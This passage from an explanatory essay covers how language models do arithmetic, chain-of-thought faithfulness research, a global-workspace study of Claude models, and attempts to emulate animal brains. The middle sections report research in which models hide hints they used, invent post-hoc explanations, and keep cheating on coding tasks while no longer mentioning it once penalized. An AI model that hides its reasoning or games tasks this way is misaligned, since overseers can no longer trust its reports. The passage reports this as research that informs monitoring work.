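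People also memorize the sums of single digits, but at school they learn to finish the ones column before starting on the tens. The two methods should fail differently. A person who forgets to carry the 1 answers 85. The two-path method would also give 85 if the estimate fell below 90, but it would give 105 if the estimate rose above 100, and forgetting a carry can't produce that error.

The model also uses these features on text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, apparently because the journal's volumes count up from 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

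The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, so the model had not switched to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add because this helped it predict text containing sums. It learned separately to describe the school method, which helped it predict text in which people explain sums, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match the way it adds.

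### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other small models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. All three represent a number a by a vector close to

C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

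where C is a matrix fitted to the model. The first entry places the number on a ruler. Each pair of cosine and sine places it on a dial that returns to its starting point after T units. On the ten-unit dial, 6, 36 and 96 share a position, so this dial records the last digit. The two-unit dial records whether the number is odd or even. A ruler and one dial together trace out a helix.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. One unit on the ten-unit dial is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the hundred-unit dial, where one unit is 3.6 degrees, they add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

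Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses this helix by running the model on one sum, saving its vector for the first number, and inserting that vector while the model worked on a different sum. Inserting the whole vector raised the model's score for the first sum's answer by 8.34 on average at the most effective layer. Inserting only the helix, which consists of nine numbers, raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. Deleting the helix from the vector harmed addition about as much as deleting the entire vector.

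The helix explains less of how GPT-J does division or multiplies by 1.5. There is also some dispute about addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who conclude that models use a collection of rules of thumb instead of one algorithm. The ruler and the ten-unit dial resemble the rough size and last digit that Haiku computes, so the accounts may partly overlap.

All four models are small by current standards, and larger ones may add differently. People have written many explanations of how to carry a 1, but training on human text did not lead these models to compute sums that way. It did not produce a process match even for a task that children learn as a fixed procedure.

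### Whether a chain of thought is accurate

A chain of thought is faithful if its steps correspond to the steps that produced the answer. Researchers test this by changing the question and seeing whether the chain mentions what changed, or by changing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes too. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes early examples of both. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that superficial cues in a prompt could determine a model's answer while the chain gave other reasons for it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains short or inserted mistakes, and the models could still reach the right answer, so the models had not needed all the steps they wrote.

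In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the first test to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

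These rates apply to easily hidden influences on multiple-choice questions. A model may leave out a hint and still depend on the other steps it writes, so the rates do not mean that 61% to 75% of all reasoning in chains is invented. But models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to standard questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when the question swaps the rivers, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others on these tests, but not entirely faithful.

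Tracing a model's internal computation can also reveal that the steps it reports are not the ones it used. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a mathematics problem on which Claude chose the final number first and then worked out steps that would lead to it.

Later research has found that the accuracy of the steps models report varies with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that an experiment found QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the experiment tested only hints in which the user suggests an answer. Other researchers found that a model's private drafts may be more faithful than its visible output. A chain of thought can also be accurate in what it states but omit the factor a supervisor most needs to know about.

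### People's explanations of their own choices

People misreport their reasons too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

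In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare Haiku's account of how it adds numbers with an experiment on choice blindness. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people failed to notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

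Like the shoppers' explanation, Haiku's is a reasonable guess based on how people usually do such things. But Dehaene and Naccache, citing K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, write that people have genuine insight into slow, step-by-step thinking. Someone who carries a 1 on paper can usually say so correctly, and Newell and Simon's think-aloud method relied on that ability. Haiku described a step-by-step procedure that it had not carried out, so a researcher who treated its explanation as a think-aloud transcript would have reconstructed the wrong program.

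### How reinforcement learning changes the written steps

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how rewarding a model only for correct answers can change its chain of thought. It trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first giving it examples of written-out reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from about 16% to 71%. The model wrote longer chains and developed some humanlike habits, such as stopping to reconsider an earlier step, but its chains also mixed languages and became hard to read.

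For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This made the chains easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance, so at least in that experiment, there was a small trade-off between humanlike language and ability.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported that the chains of thought of OpenAI's o3 repeatedly used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" in senses that readers found hard to work out.

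Unusual wording does not prove unusual reasoning, since a person's private notes can also be unreadable to others. Reinforcement learning can make chains of thought more accurate, at least at first. Chen and colleagues found that training on correct answers made a model more likely to mention the hints it was given, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The evidence comes from a handful of models and is too thin to establish that chains of thought steadily become less human as performance rises.

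Rewarding a model for writing chains of thought that look more like honest human reasoning can make those chains less informative. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever its chain revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it.

### The global workspace theory

Models and people reach the same answer to an addition problem by different steps. There is better evidence that models resemble people in how they handle information they can put into words. This evidence comes from tests of global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain why people are aware of only a small part of what their brains do.

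On this theory, the brain has many specialized processes that run in parallel outside awareness, such as keeping balance or parsing a sentence. A little of their information enters a shared workspace, where it becomes available to all of them. A person can then talk about that information, hold it in mind and use it for an unfamiliar task. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory based on neurons with long-distance connections. It predicts "ignition", in which a strong enough stimulus sets off sudden, widespread activity after about a quarter of a second, while the activity from a weaker one fades. The workspace can hold only a little information at once, which is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see somebody in a gorilla suit.

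Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other Anthropic models. They began by finding the information that a model is in a position to put into words. The logit lens does this only crudely, so Gurnee and colleagues added a correction. They multiply an inner layer's vector by a matrix J, which allows for the processing in the layers after it:

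J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over 1,000 texts and all positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the layer's vector at word t, and h_final(t′) is the last layer's vector at the same word or a later one. J therefore measures how a small change in the inner layer typically affects what the model goes on to write. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. This method, the Jacobian lens, gives each word in the vocabulary a direction within a layer. Combinations of a few of these directions make up the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity.

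### Swapping and removing concepts

The J-space contains steps that the model never writes. When Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in its middle layers, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

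To test whether any representation of a spider would have worked as well, the team derived vectors for the unspoken concepts without using the lens. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part gave the predicted answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When the team also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space, swapping the remainder gave that answer on only 6%.

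The theory also predicts that routine processing can do without the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
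| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

The model could still write Spanish and spot the French sentence, but it gave wrong answers to questions that required it to use the identity of the language. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each word. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgments hardly changed.

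The removal hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The model seems to do work in the written steps that it would otherwise have to do silently. A chain of thought can therefore be necessary for an answer even though it is an incomplete record of how the model reached that answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also found signs of ignition. They blended the vectors for two country names in varying proportions and inserted the blend into a sentence. Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the activity was close to that for one country or the other, and it switched sharply between them as the proportions changed.

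### How far the resemblance goes

Gurnee and colleagues searched for information that a model can report, so the model's ability to report what they found is unsurprising. They also found that the model reasons with this information, which is more interesting. However, when they exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, or 101 at double strength. The lens covers only concepts with single-token names, lists them without showing how they relate, and sometimes produces words that nobody can interpret.

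Anthropic built both the models and the lens, so outside checks matter. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) collects several that Anthropic invited. One is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and replicated some of the findings on a model with public parameters. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but they helped to create the theory it supports. They also say it is unclear whether the model's capacity limits match those of people, whose working memory they put at three or four items. About 25 directions are active at once, though many are facets of one idea. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, the J-space holds about six of them, and only one or two in any single layer.

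The workspace exists in the model before developers train it to act as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems develop this organization because it is useful. If so, a capable AI might develop it without copying people. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the experiment cannot show whether the workspace arose because it is useful or because the model imitated people. A similar test on a capable network trained without human data would help.

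Language models also differ greatly from the brain. Gurnee and colleagues did not find the separate specialized modules that the theory describes. Loops between brain regions can sustain a thought for as long as a person attends to it, whereas information passes through a language model's layers once for each word. To think for longer, the model has to write something and read it back. But it can retrieve its own internal representations from anywhere earlier in the text, while a person's working memory fades within seconds.

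## Attempts to rebuild animal brains in software

Whole brain emulation starts from a brain's structure and activity instead of from records of what people say and do. Researchers have built partial models of worm, fly, fish and mouse brains, but nobody has faithfully emulated a whole animal, not even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons and whose wiring was published in 1986.

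### From a living brain to a running model

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building a model that runs. To emulate one particular animal, researchers would have to:

1. Record its neurons while it is alive. The most common method for large numbers of neurons is calcium imaging, in which the neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when they fire.
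2. Kill the animal, preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope.
3. Trace the neurons. Software follows each one from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people then correct the software's mistakes, a job known as proofreading.
4. Choose equations for the neurons and synapses, and use the recordings to set the numbers in them.
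5. Connect the model to a simulated body, then compare its neural activity and behaviour with the animal's.

Most projects take the wiring from one animal and the recordings from others, because datasets that contain both for the same animal are very rare.

Modellers also have to decide how much detail to include. The simplest models use point neurons, which have no internal structure. More detailed ones divide each neuron into compartments and calculate the current through each type of ion channel, a pore that lets charged atoms cross the cell's membrane. Greater detail requires more measurements, which nobody has made for most neurons.

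### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. As the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), it does not give the strength of a synapse, the delay before a signal takes effect, or the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. Twenty synapses between one pair of neurons might therefore have a much larger effect than twenty between another pair. Electron microscope images also contain little information about the receptors at each synapse, and they often miss gap junctions, which connect neurons electrically.

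Neurons can also signal without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides and other chemicals that spread through the tissue and change how distant cells behave. The worm's genes code for more than 300 neuropeptides. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons with light, one at a time, and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because of chemicals released outside the synapses.

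A connectome also records the wiring of a dead brain at a single moment. It does not include the rules by which synapses form, change strength and disappear, so a model built from wiring alone has fixed connections and cannot learn as the animal did. A person emulated this way could use old skills but not acquire new ones.

Nobody knows how many of these details an emulation needs. As many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, yet both worms crawl and feed normally. The differences might not matter much, or they might explain why one worm behaves slightly differently from another. If they do, a general map of the species would be enough to emulate a typical worm, but not a particular one.

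### The worm

The worm's first connectome took 15 years. John White and colleagues printed the microscope images and traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens, because their computer had only 64 kilobytes of memory. They combined slices from several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms.

The map did not quickly lead to an emulation. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, joined a model of the worm's neurons to a simulated body that could crawl. But signals passed only from the neurons to the muscles, so the simulated worm could not respond to what it touched or smelled. The developers also lacked electrical measurements for most of the worm's ion channels and had to use values from other species.

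BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, added the missing feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses a chemical, zigzags towards it and receives new sensory signals as it moves. When Zhao's team removed the synapses or the gap junctions, the worm moved forward less well, so the network contributed to the behaviour.

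The BAAIWorm team had electrical recordings to check only five of its model neurons, and estimated the electrical behaviour of the rest from neurons with similar functions. It then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings, but many different synapse settings might have fitted those recordings equally well. BAAIWorm also omits more than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one behaviour, while a real worm can sleep, search for food and learn to avoid a smell it associates with illness.

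Quilee Simeon and colleagues ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worm's brain activity from its earlier activity. The networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57. At that rate, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. This is a simulation, not an emulation, because nothing in the trained network has to correspond to the worm's synapses. The amount of data it needs is an argument for including the wiring, which might rule out many wrong models in advance.

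### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, but one of the most successful brain models so far is a very simple model of the fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a connectome with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron in the model follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" equations:

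dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input it is receiving. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how fast the voltage responds, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how fast the input fades. Without input, the voltage leaks back to −52 mV. If it reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike adds an amount w to the g of each neuron it connects to:

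w = ±0.275 mV × number of synapses

The sign is positive if the first neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues inferred the sign from the neuron's neurotransmitter, which software predicted from the microscope images.

For example, suppose a neuron connects to another by 100 excitatory synapses. One spike adds 27.5 mV to g, but this input fades faster than the voltage can respond. The equations give a maximum voltage rise of 4.3 mV, about 9 milliseconds after the input arrives. The receiving neuron needs a rise of 7 mV, so it does not fire. If two such neurons send it a spike at the same time, the voltage rises by 8.7 mV and it fires.

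Shiu and colleagues fitted only one constant themselves, the 0.275 mV. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove the motor neuron MN9 at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the tube through which a fly eats. The other constants came from earlier experiments and models.

### Predictions about taste and grooming

Despite leaving out so much, the model made several correct predictions that nobody had tested before. For example, researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e made flies like low concentrations of salt. In the model, activating these neurons made MN9 less active. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate them in real flies, which became less likely to extend the proboscis for weak sugar water. The model also correctly predicted that activating Ir94e neurons would not stop a fly from responding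 to strong sugar water, while activating bitter-sensing neurons would.

These results depended on the wiring. When the team randomly shuffled the connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas with the real weights it did so in all of them. Further evidence came from a second circuit, which makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell there, by 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and calcium imaging confirmed it. Someone looking only at the synapse counts would probably have expected both groups to do so.

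Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Most of these predictions came from a single test, in which they activated 106 types of neuron and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis:

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But 92 of the types did not make the proboscis extend, so a model that always predicted no extension would have scored 87%. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 predictions of extension were correct. Excluding this test, 84% of the model's predictions were correct.

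These were mostly yes-or-no questions about which neurons respond, or which ones a response depends on, in two short circuits. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. So the 91% does not mean that the model reproduces 91% of a fly's brain activity or behaviour, and the tests did not cover flying, courtship or memory.

The errors come partly from what the connectome and the equations leave out. A neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by silencing another neuron that normally holds the response back. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also failed on a neuron called Usnea. When the researchers blocked an enzyme that Usnea needs to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests it works through chemical signals that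 the model leaves out.

The result also depends on a guess about glutamate, a neurotransmitter that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory everywhere. When they treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. By contrast, changing the fitted constant by 30% in either direction lowered accuracy only to 85–88%.

### Giving the fly a body

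Shiu's model includes the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, which corresponds to our spinal cord and contains the neurons that drive the legs and wings. A model without the cord needs something else to turn the brain's signals into steps. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, reports that about 1,300 neurons carry signals down from the brain to the cord and about 1,800 carry signals up. The connectome suggests that much of the fly's behaviour depends on local loops between parts of the body and nearby circuits, according to The Transmitter's article *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

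In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. It released a video of a simulated fly whose brain, it said, was an emulation of more than 125,000 neurons. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon published code for the brain, which is based on Shiu's 2024 model, but not for the new part, the connection between brain and body. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, also co-authored the *State of Brain Emulation Report*.

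Eon used reinforcement learning for its fly, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, although The Decoder contrasts the fly with earlier projects that used reinforcement learning instead of brain data. The company combined an existing fly connectome, part of a model of the fly's visual system and a published simulation of its body, then trained the combination to walk like a fly. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might walk. He said that without details of Eon's method, nobody can tell whether its fly is more accurate than one controlled by a random network. Shiu partly agreed, calling Eon's fly "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggesting the terms "digital twin" or "embodied model".

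In September 2026, *Cell* published a more complete map, the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synapses. Because the map includes the nerve cord, modellers can now follow signals from the brain to the motor neurons. Janelia, which led the mapping, has also shown a model that joins a fly's nervous system to a body, though the model has not yet been peer reviewed.

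Members of the public soon posted videos in which the male connectome appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, run the shooter Doom and control a robot. Mineault examined the code he could find and concluded that most of these projects did not send signals all the way from the senses to the muscles through an intact connectome. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said it had been trained on a single song and could not play others. Some of the other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or changed the strengths of its synapses. Either kind of training might have produced the behaviour regardless of the original wiring.

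### The digital sphinx

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility by giving a fly's body the connectome of a worm, which has no legs. They began the project before Eon's announcement and finished the first version of the paper soon after it.

Their model had three parts:

- **The body** was a physical simulation of a fly, with 42 actuators to move its six legs and 148 sensors that reported the position and movement of its joints and body.
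- **The brain** was a network of the worm's 302 neurons. The researchers set the connection strengths from the number of synapses and did not train them.
- **The decoder** was an artificial neural network that read the activity of the worm's motor neurons and sent commands to the fly's legs.

Signals from the fly's sensors went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random mixtures, so a neuron that detects smells in a real worm might have received the angle of a knee. Brunton and colleagues then trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more closely the legs' movements matched recordings of real walking flies.

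After training, the simulated fly walked realistically, with joint angles and leg coordination like a real fly's. The worm's neurons were active in regular cycles. Yet the model was biologically meaningless, because worms wriggle rather than walk, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total.

A simplified example shows why the wrong brain can still work. The angle of a joint during steady walking rises and falls roughly like a sine wave, and each leg is at a different point in the cycle. Suppose one worm neuron's activity follows sin(ωt) and another's follows cos(ωt), where ω sets the speed of stepping. The decoder can produce a leg movement that lags the first neuron by 60° by adding the two in the right proportions:

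sin(ωt − 60°) = 0.5 × sin(ωt) − 0.87 × cos(ωt)

Mixing the two neurons' signals in different proportions gives any other lag, so two neurons are enough to time all six legs. They only need to vary at the right speed, even if they have nothing to do with walking. In the digital sphinx, they varied at that speed because the moving legs sent them rhythmic signals.

Brunton and colleagues compare this to reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a random network unchanged and train only the part that reads its activity. They argue that a random network would have produced walking as well as the worm's connectome did, because only the decoder was trained.

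### Why behaviour cannot validate an emulation

The digital sphinx is a physical example of the problem Block described with his lookup table, because it behaves like a fly but its behaviour has different causes. A trained decoder makes the problem worse. It can compensate for almost any error in the brain model, so when the walk looks right, researchers cannot tell whether the model was accurate or the decoder corrected its mistakes. This uncertainty does not matter if the goal is only to build a robot that walks.

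*eLife* published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026 as a reviewed preprint, before any revision. The editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but the three reviewers had reservations. One pointed out that Brunton's team said a random network would do equally well but had never run one. The reviewer suggested replacing the worm's connectome with a random network, or shuffling its connections, to test whether the wiring made any difference.

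Two reviewers also questioned whether the model was as meaningless as the paper claimed. Flies probably walk using circuits that generate a rhythm, and worms have rhythmic circuits for wriggling, so the training might have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's network to the legs. The rhythmic signals from the legs are a simpler explanation, but an experiment without those signals would help decide between the two. The result may also be specific to walking. One reviewer suspects that a worm's connectome would be much harder to adapt to a task such as navigating by sight.

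The same reviewer asked how the researchers could have recognized a meaningless model if they had not made it meaningless on purpose. If they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses correctly, the fly would have walked just as well, and its gait would not have shown whether the brain model was any good.

Shiu's team shuffled the model's connections and found that the response to sugar almost disappeared. It then silenced or activated particular neurons in both the model and living flies. The team read the activity of the fly's own motor neuron, so there was no trained decoder that could hide errors. A stricter test would record thousands of neurons in an animal and check whether the model predicts their activity in situations not used to fit it. Nobody has published such tests for Eon's embodied fly.

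### Recording and mapping the same fish

The larval zebrafish is the best candidate for the stricter test. At about five days old it has roughly 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so a microscope can record activity in most of its brain at once. For a dataset called ZAPBench, Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other images. They are also reconstructing the same fish's connectome, which will let modellers measure how much the wiring helps predict the activity.

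Predictions from brain activity alone have had limited success. One model, trained on raw video of the fish's brain, predicted the next time step well but later ones less well. Adding two other fish to the training data did not help, possibly because their brains differed too much or because the method was still new.

Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a small region of the fish's brain that keeps the eyes still between movements. They built a very simple model from one fish's wiring, and it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in that region respond to eye position in 20 other fish.

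The fish recordings are slow. ZAPBench took about one image of the brain per second, while some zebrafish neurons fire 40 or 50 times a second in bursts. Calcium imaging therefore misses the order in which neurons fire, which modellers need to work out which neuron affected which. Researchers have used newer proteins that respond directly to voltage to record between 25,000 and 33,000 neurons about 200 times a second, but the published data come from one fish.

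### Costs and coverage from worms to humans

Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which researchers had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. Mapping has gone further than recording, at least in small animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest recordings of individual neurons | Images at 10 nm resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete in about ten animals | About 150 neurons | 4–12 terabytes |
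| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with proofreading unfinished in 2025 | 70,000–80,000 neurons | About 160 terabytes |
| Adult fly | 166,700 | Complete | About the top third of the brain | About 110 terabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million neurons | 1 million terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, or about a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |

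The image sizes for the fish and the fly are calculated from the volume of their nervous systems, using the same two bytes per point that Zanichelli's team used for the worm. Researchers can reduce storage by using coarser images or compressing the files. Some recent methods shrink the files by a factor of up to 128, but a human brain would still need at least 16 million terabytes.

The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen. In 2025 dollars, the original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. These figures are probably too low for present methods, because mammals' neurons are larger and branch in more complicated ways, so proofreading takes longer. If the price fell to $1 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $70 million, about as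 much as a large laboratory project, and a human brain $86 billion.

Such a fall is possible. Newer software makes at most a tenth as many of some important tracing errors, so people have less to correct. Another method, expansion microscopy, swells the preserved tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. Researchers can then label particular proteins, which would supply some of the chemical information that electron microscopes miss. They can also give each neuron its own molecular barcode, so that software can match the pieces of a neuron even where it can't trace the branch between them.

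Recording neural activity is harder to scale up than imaging brain structure. Researchers can take years to photograph preserved tissue, but they have to record living neurons fast enough to catch each spike, through the overlying tissue and without overheating the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose starting with worms, flies and fish, in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, to learn how neurons' shape, wiring and molecules determine their activity. Researchers could then use those rules to infer how a mammal's neurons behave from their structure.

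The rules may not transfer to mammals. Most worm neurons do not fire spikes, while a mammal's usually do. Mineault notes that wiring is similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what the fly's circuits do, whereas learning has a larger role in the mammalian cortex. A rule that works in the fly's brain might therefore fail in the part of the human brain that matters most for intellectual work. Progress also depends on a small field. Zanichelli's team estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

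### Blue Brain and other large simulations

Earlier projects tried to simulate mammal brains without a complete connectome. In 2005, the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss university EPFL, and in 2009 he said that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2015, his team published a model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The researchers modeled the neurons in detail, but they used an algorithm to generate connections statistically similar to those measured in tissue samples, instead of tracing the actual connections.

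The European Union chose Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project, as a ten-year programme starting in 2013, with an intended budget of about €1 billion. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticized its narrow aims and its management. The project then changed its leadership and moved towards building databases and computing tools for other researchers. It ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain, and Blue Brain closed the following year.

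One of the reviewers of *The digital sphinx* says Blue Brain failed and should serve as a lesson that adding biological detail does not by itself lead to understanding. Blue Brain's rat model did reproduce some patterns of activity that its builders had not fitted it to, so the work had scientific value. But the model's wiring matched real rat wiring only statistically, and a rat's memories presumably depend on its particular connections. Even a perfect version of this method would produce a generic cortex that had never learned anything.

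Computers can now run much bigger models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple point neurons would take about 10^14 calculations per second, which a single modern AI chip can perform. The simulation would also need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what one chip holds, so it would have to be split across chips that constantly exchange signals. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Other groups have used clusters of graphics processors to run networks of simple neurons that approach the human brain in size.

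The size of these simulations shows how powerful the computers are, not how closely the models resemble a brain. Without a mouse's connectome, the builders of a mouse model have to estimate most connections from samples and averages, as Markram's team did. A network of 86 billion neurons with estimated connections may use as much computing power as an emulation of a person, but we have no grounds to expect it to speak or reason.

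Eon said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The largest published map of a mouse's synapses covers 0.2% of the brain, and follow-up projects aim to map 2% to 3%. Unless mapping becomes far faster, a mouse model in 2028 will also have to rely on estimated wiring, and a video of it walking will not be enough to show that it works like a mouse's brain.

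## Whether learning from people caps ability: tests in chess, Go and text prediction

A perfect copy of a chess player would win only as many games as that player does. An imperfect copy would probably win fewer, because most departures from a good player's moves are mistakes. The same reasoning seems to apply to anything that learns from records of people, including language models. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned that human data "may impose a ceiling" on performance.

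Board games are a good test of this argument because people and machines can be rated on the same scale, and websites hold records of more than a billion games by players of every skill level.

### How errors build up

A copy that is slightly worse than its teacher at each step can be much worse over a long task. If a system has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

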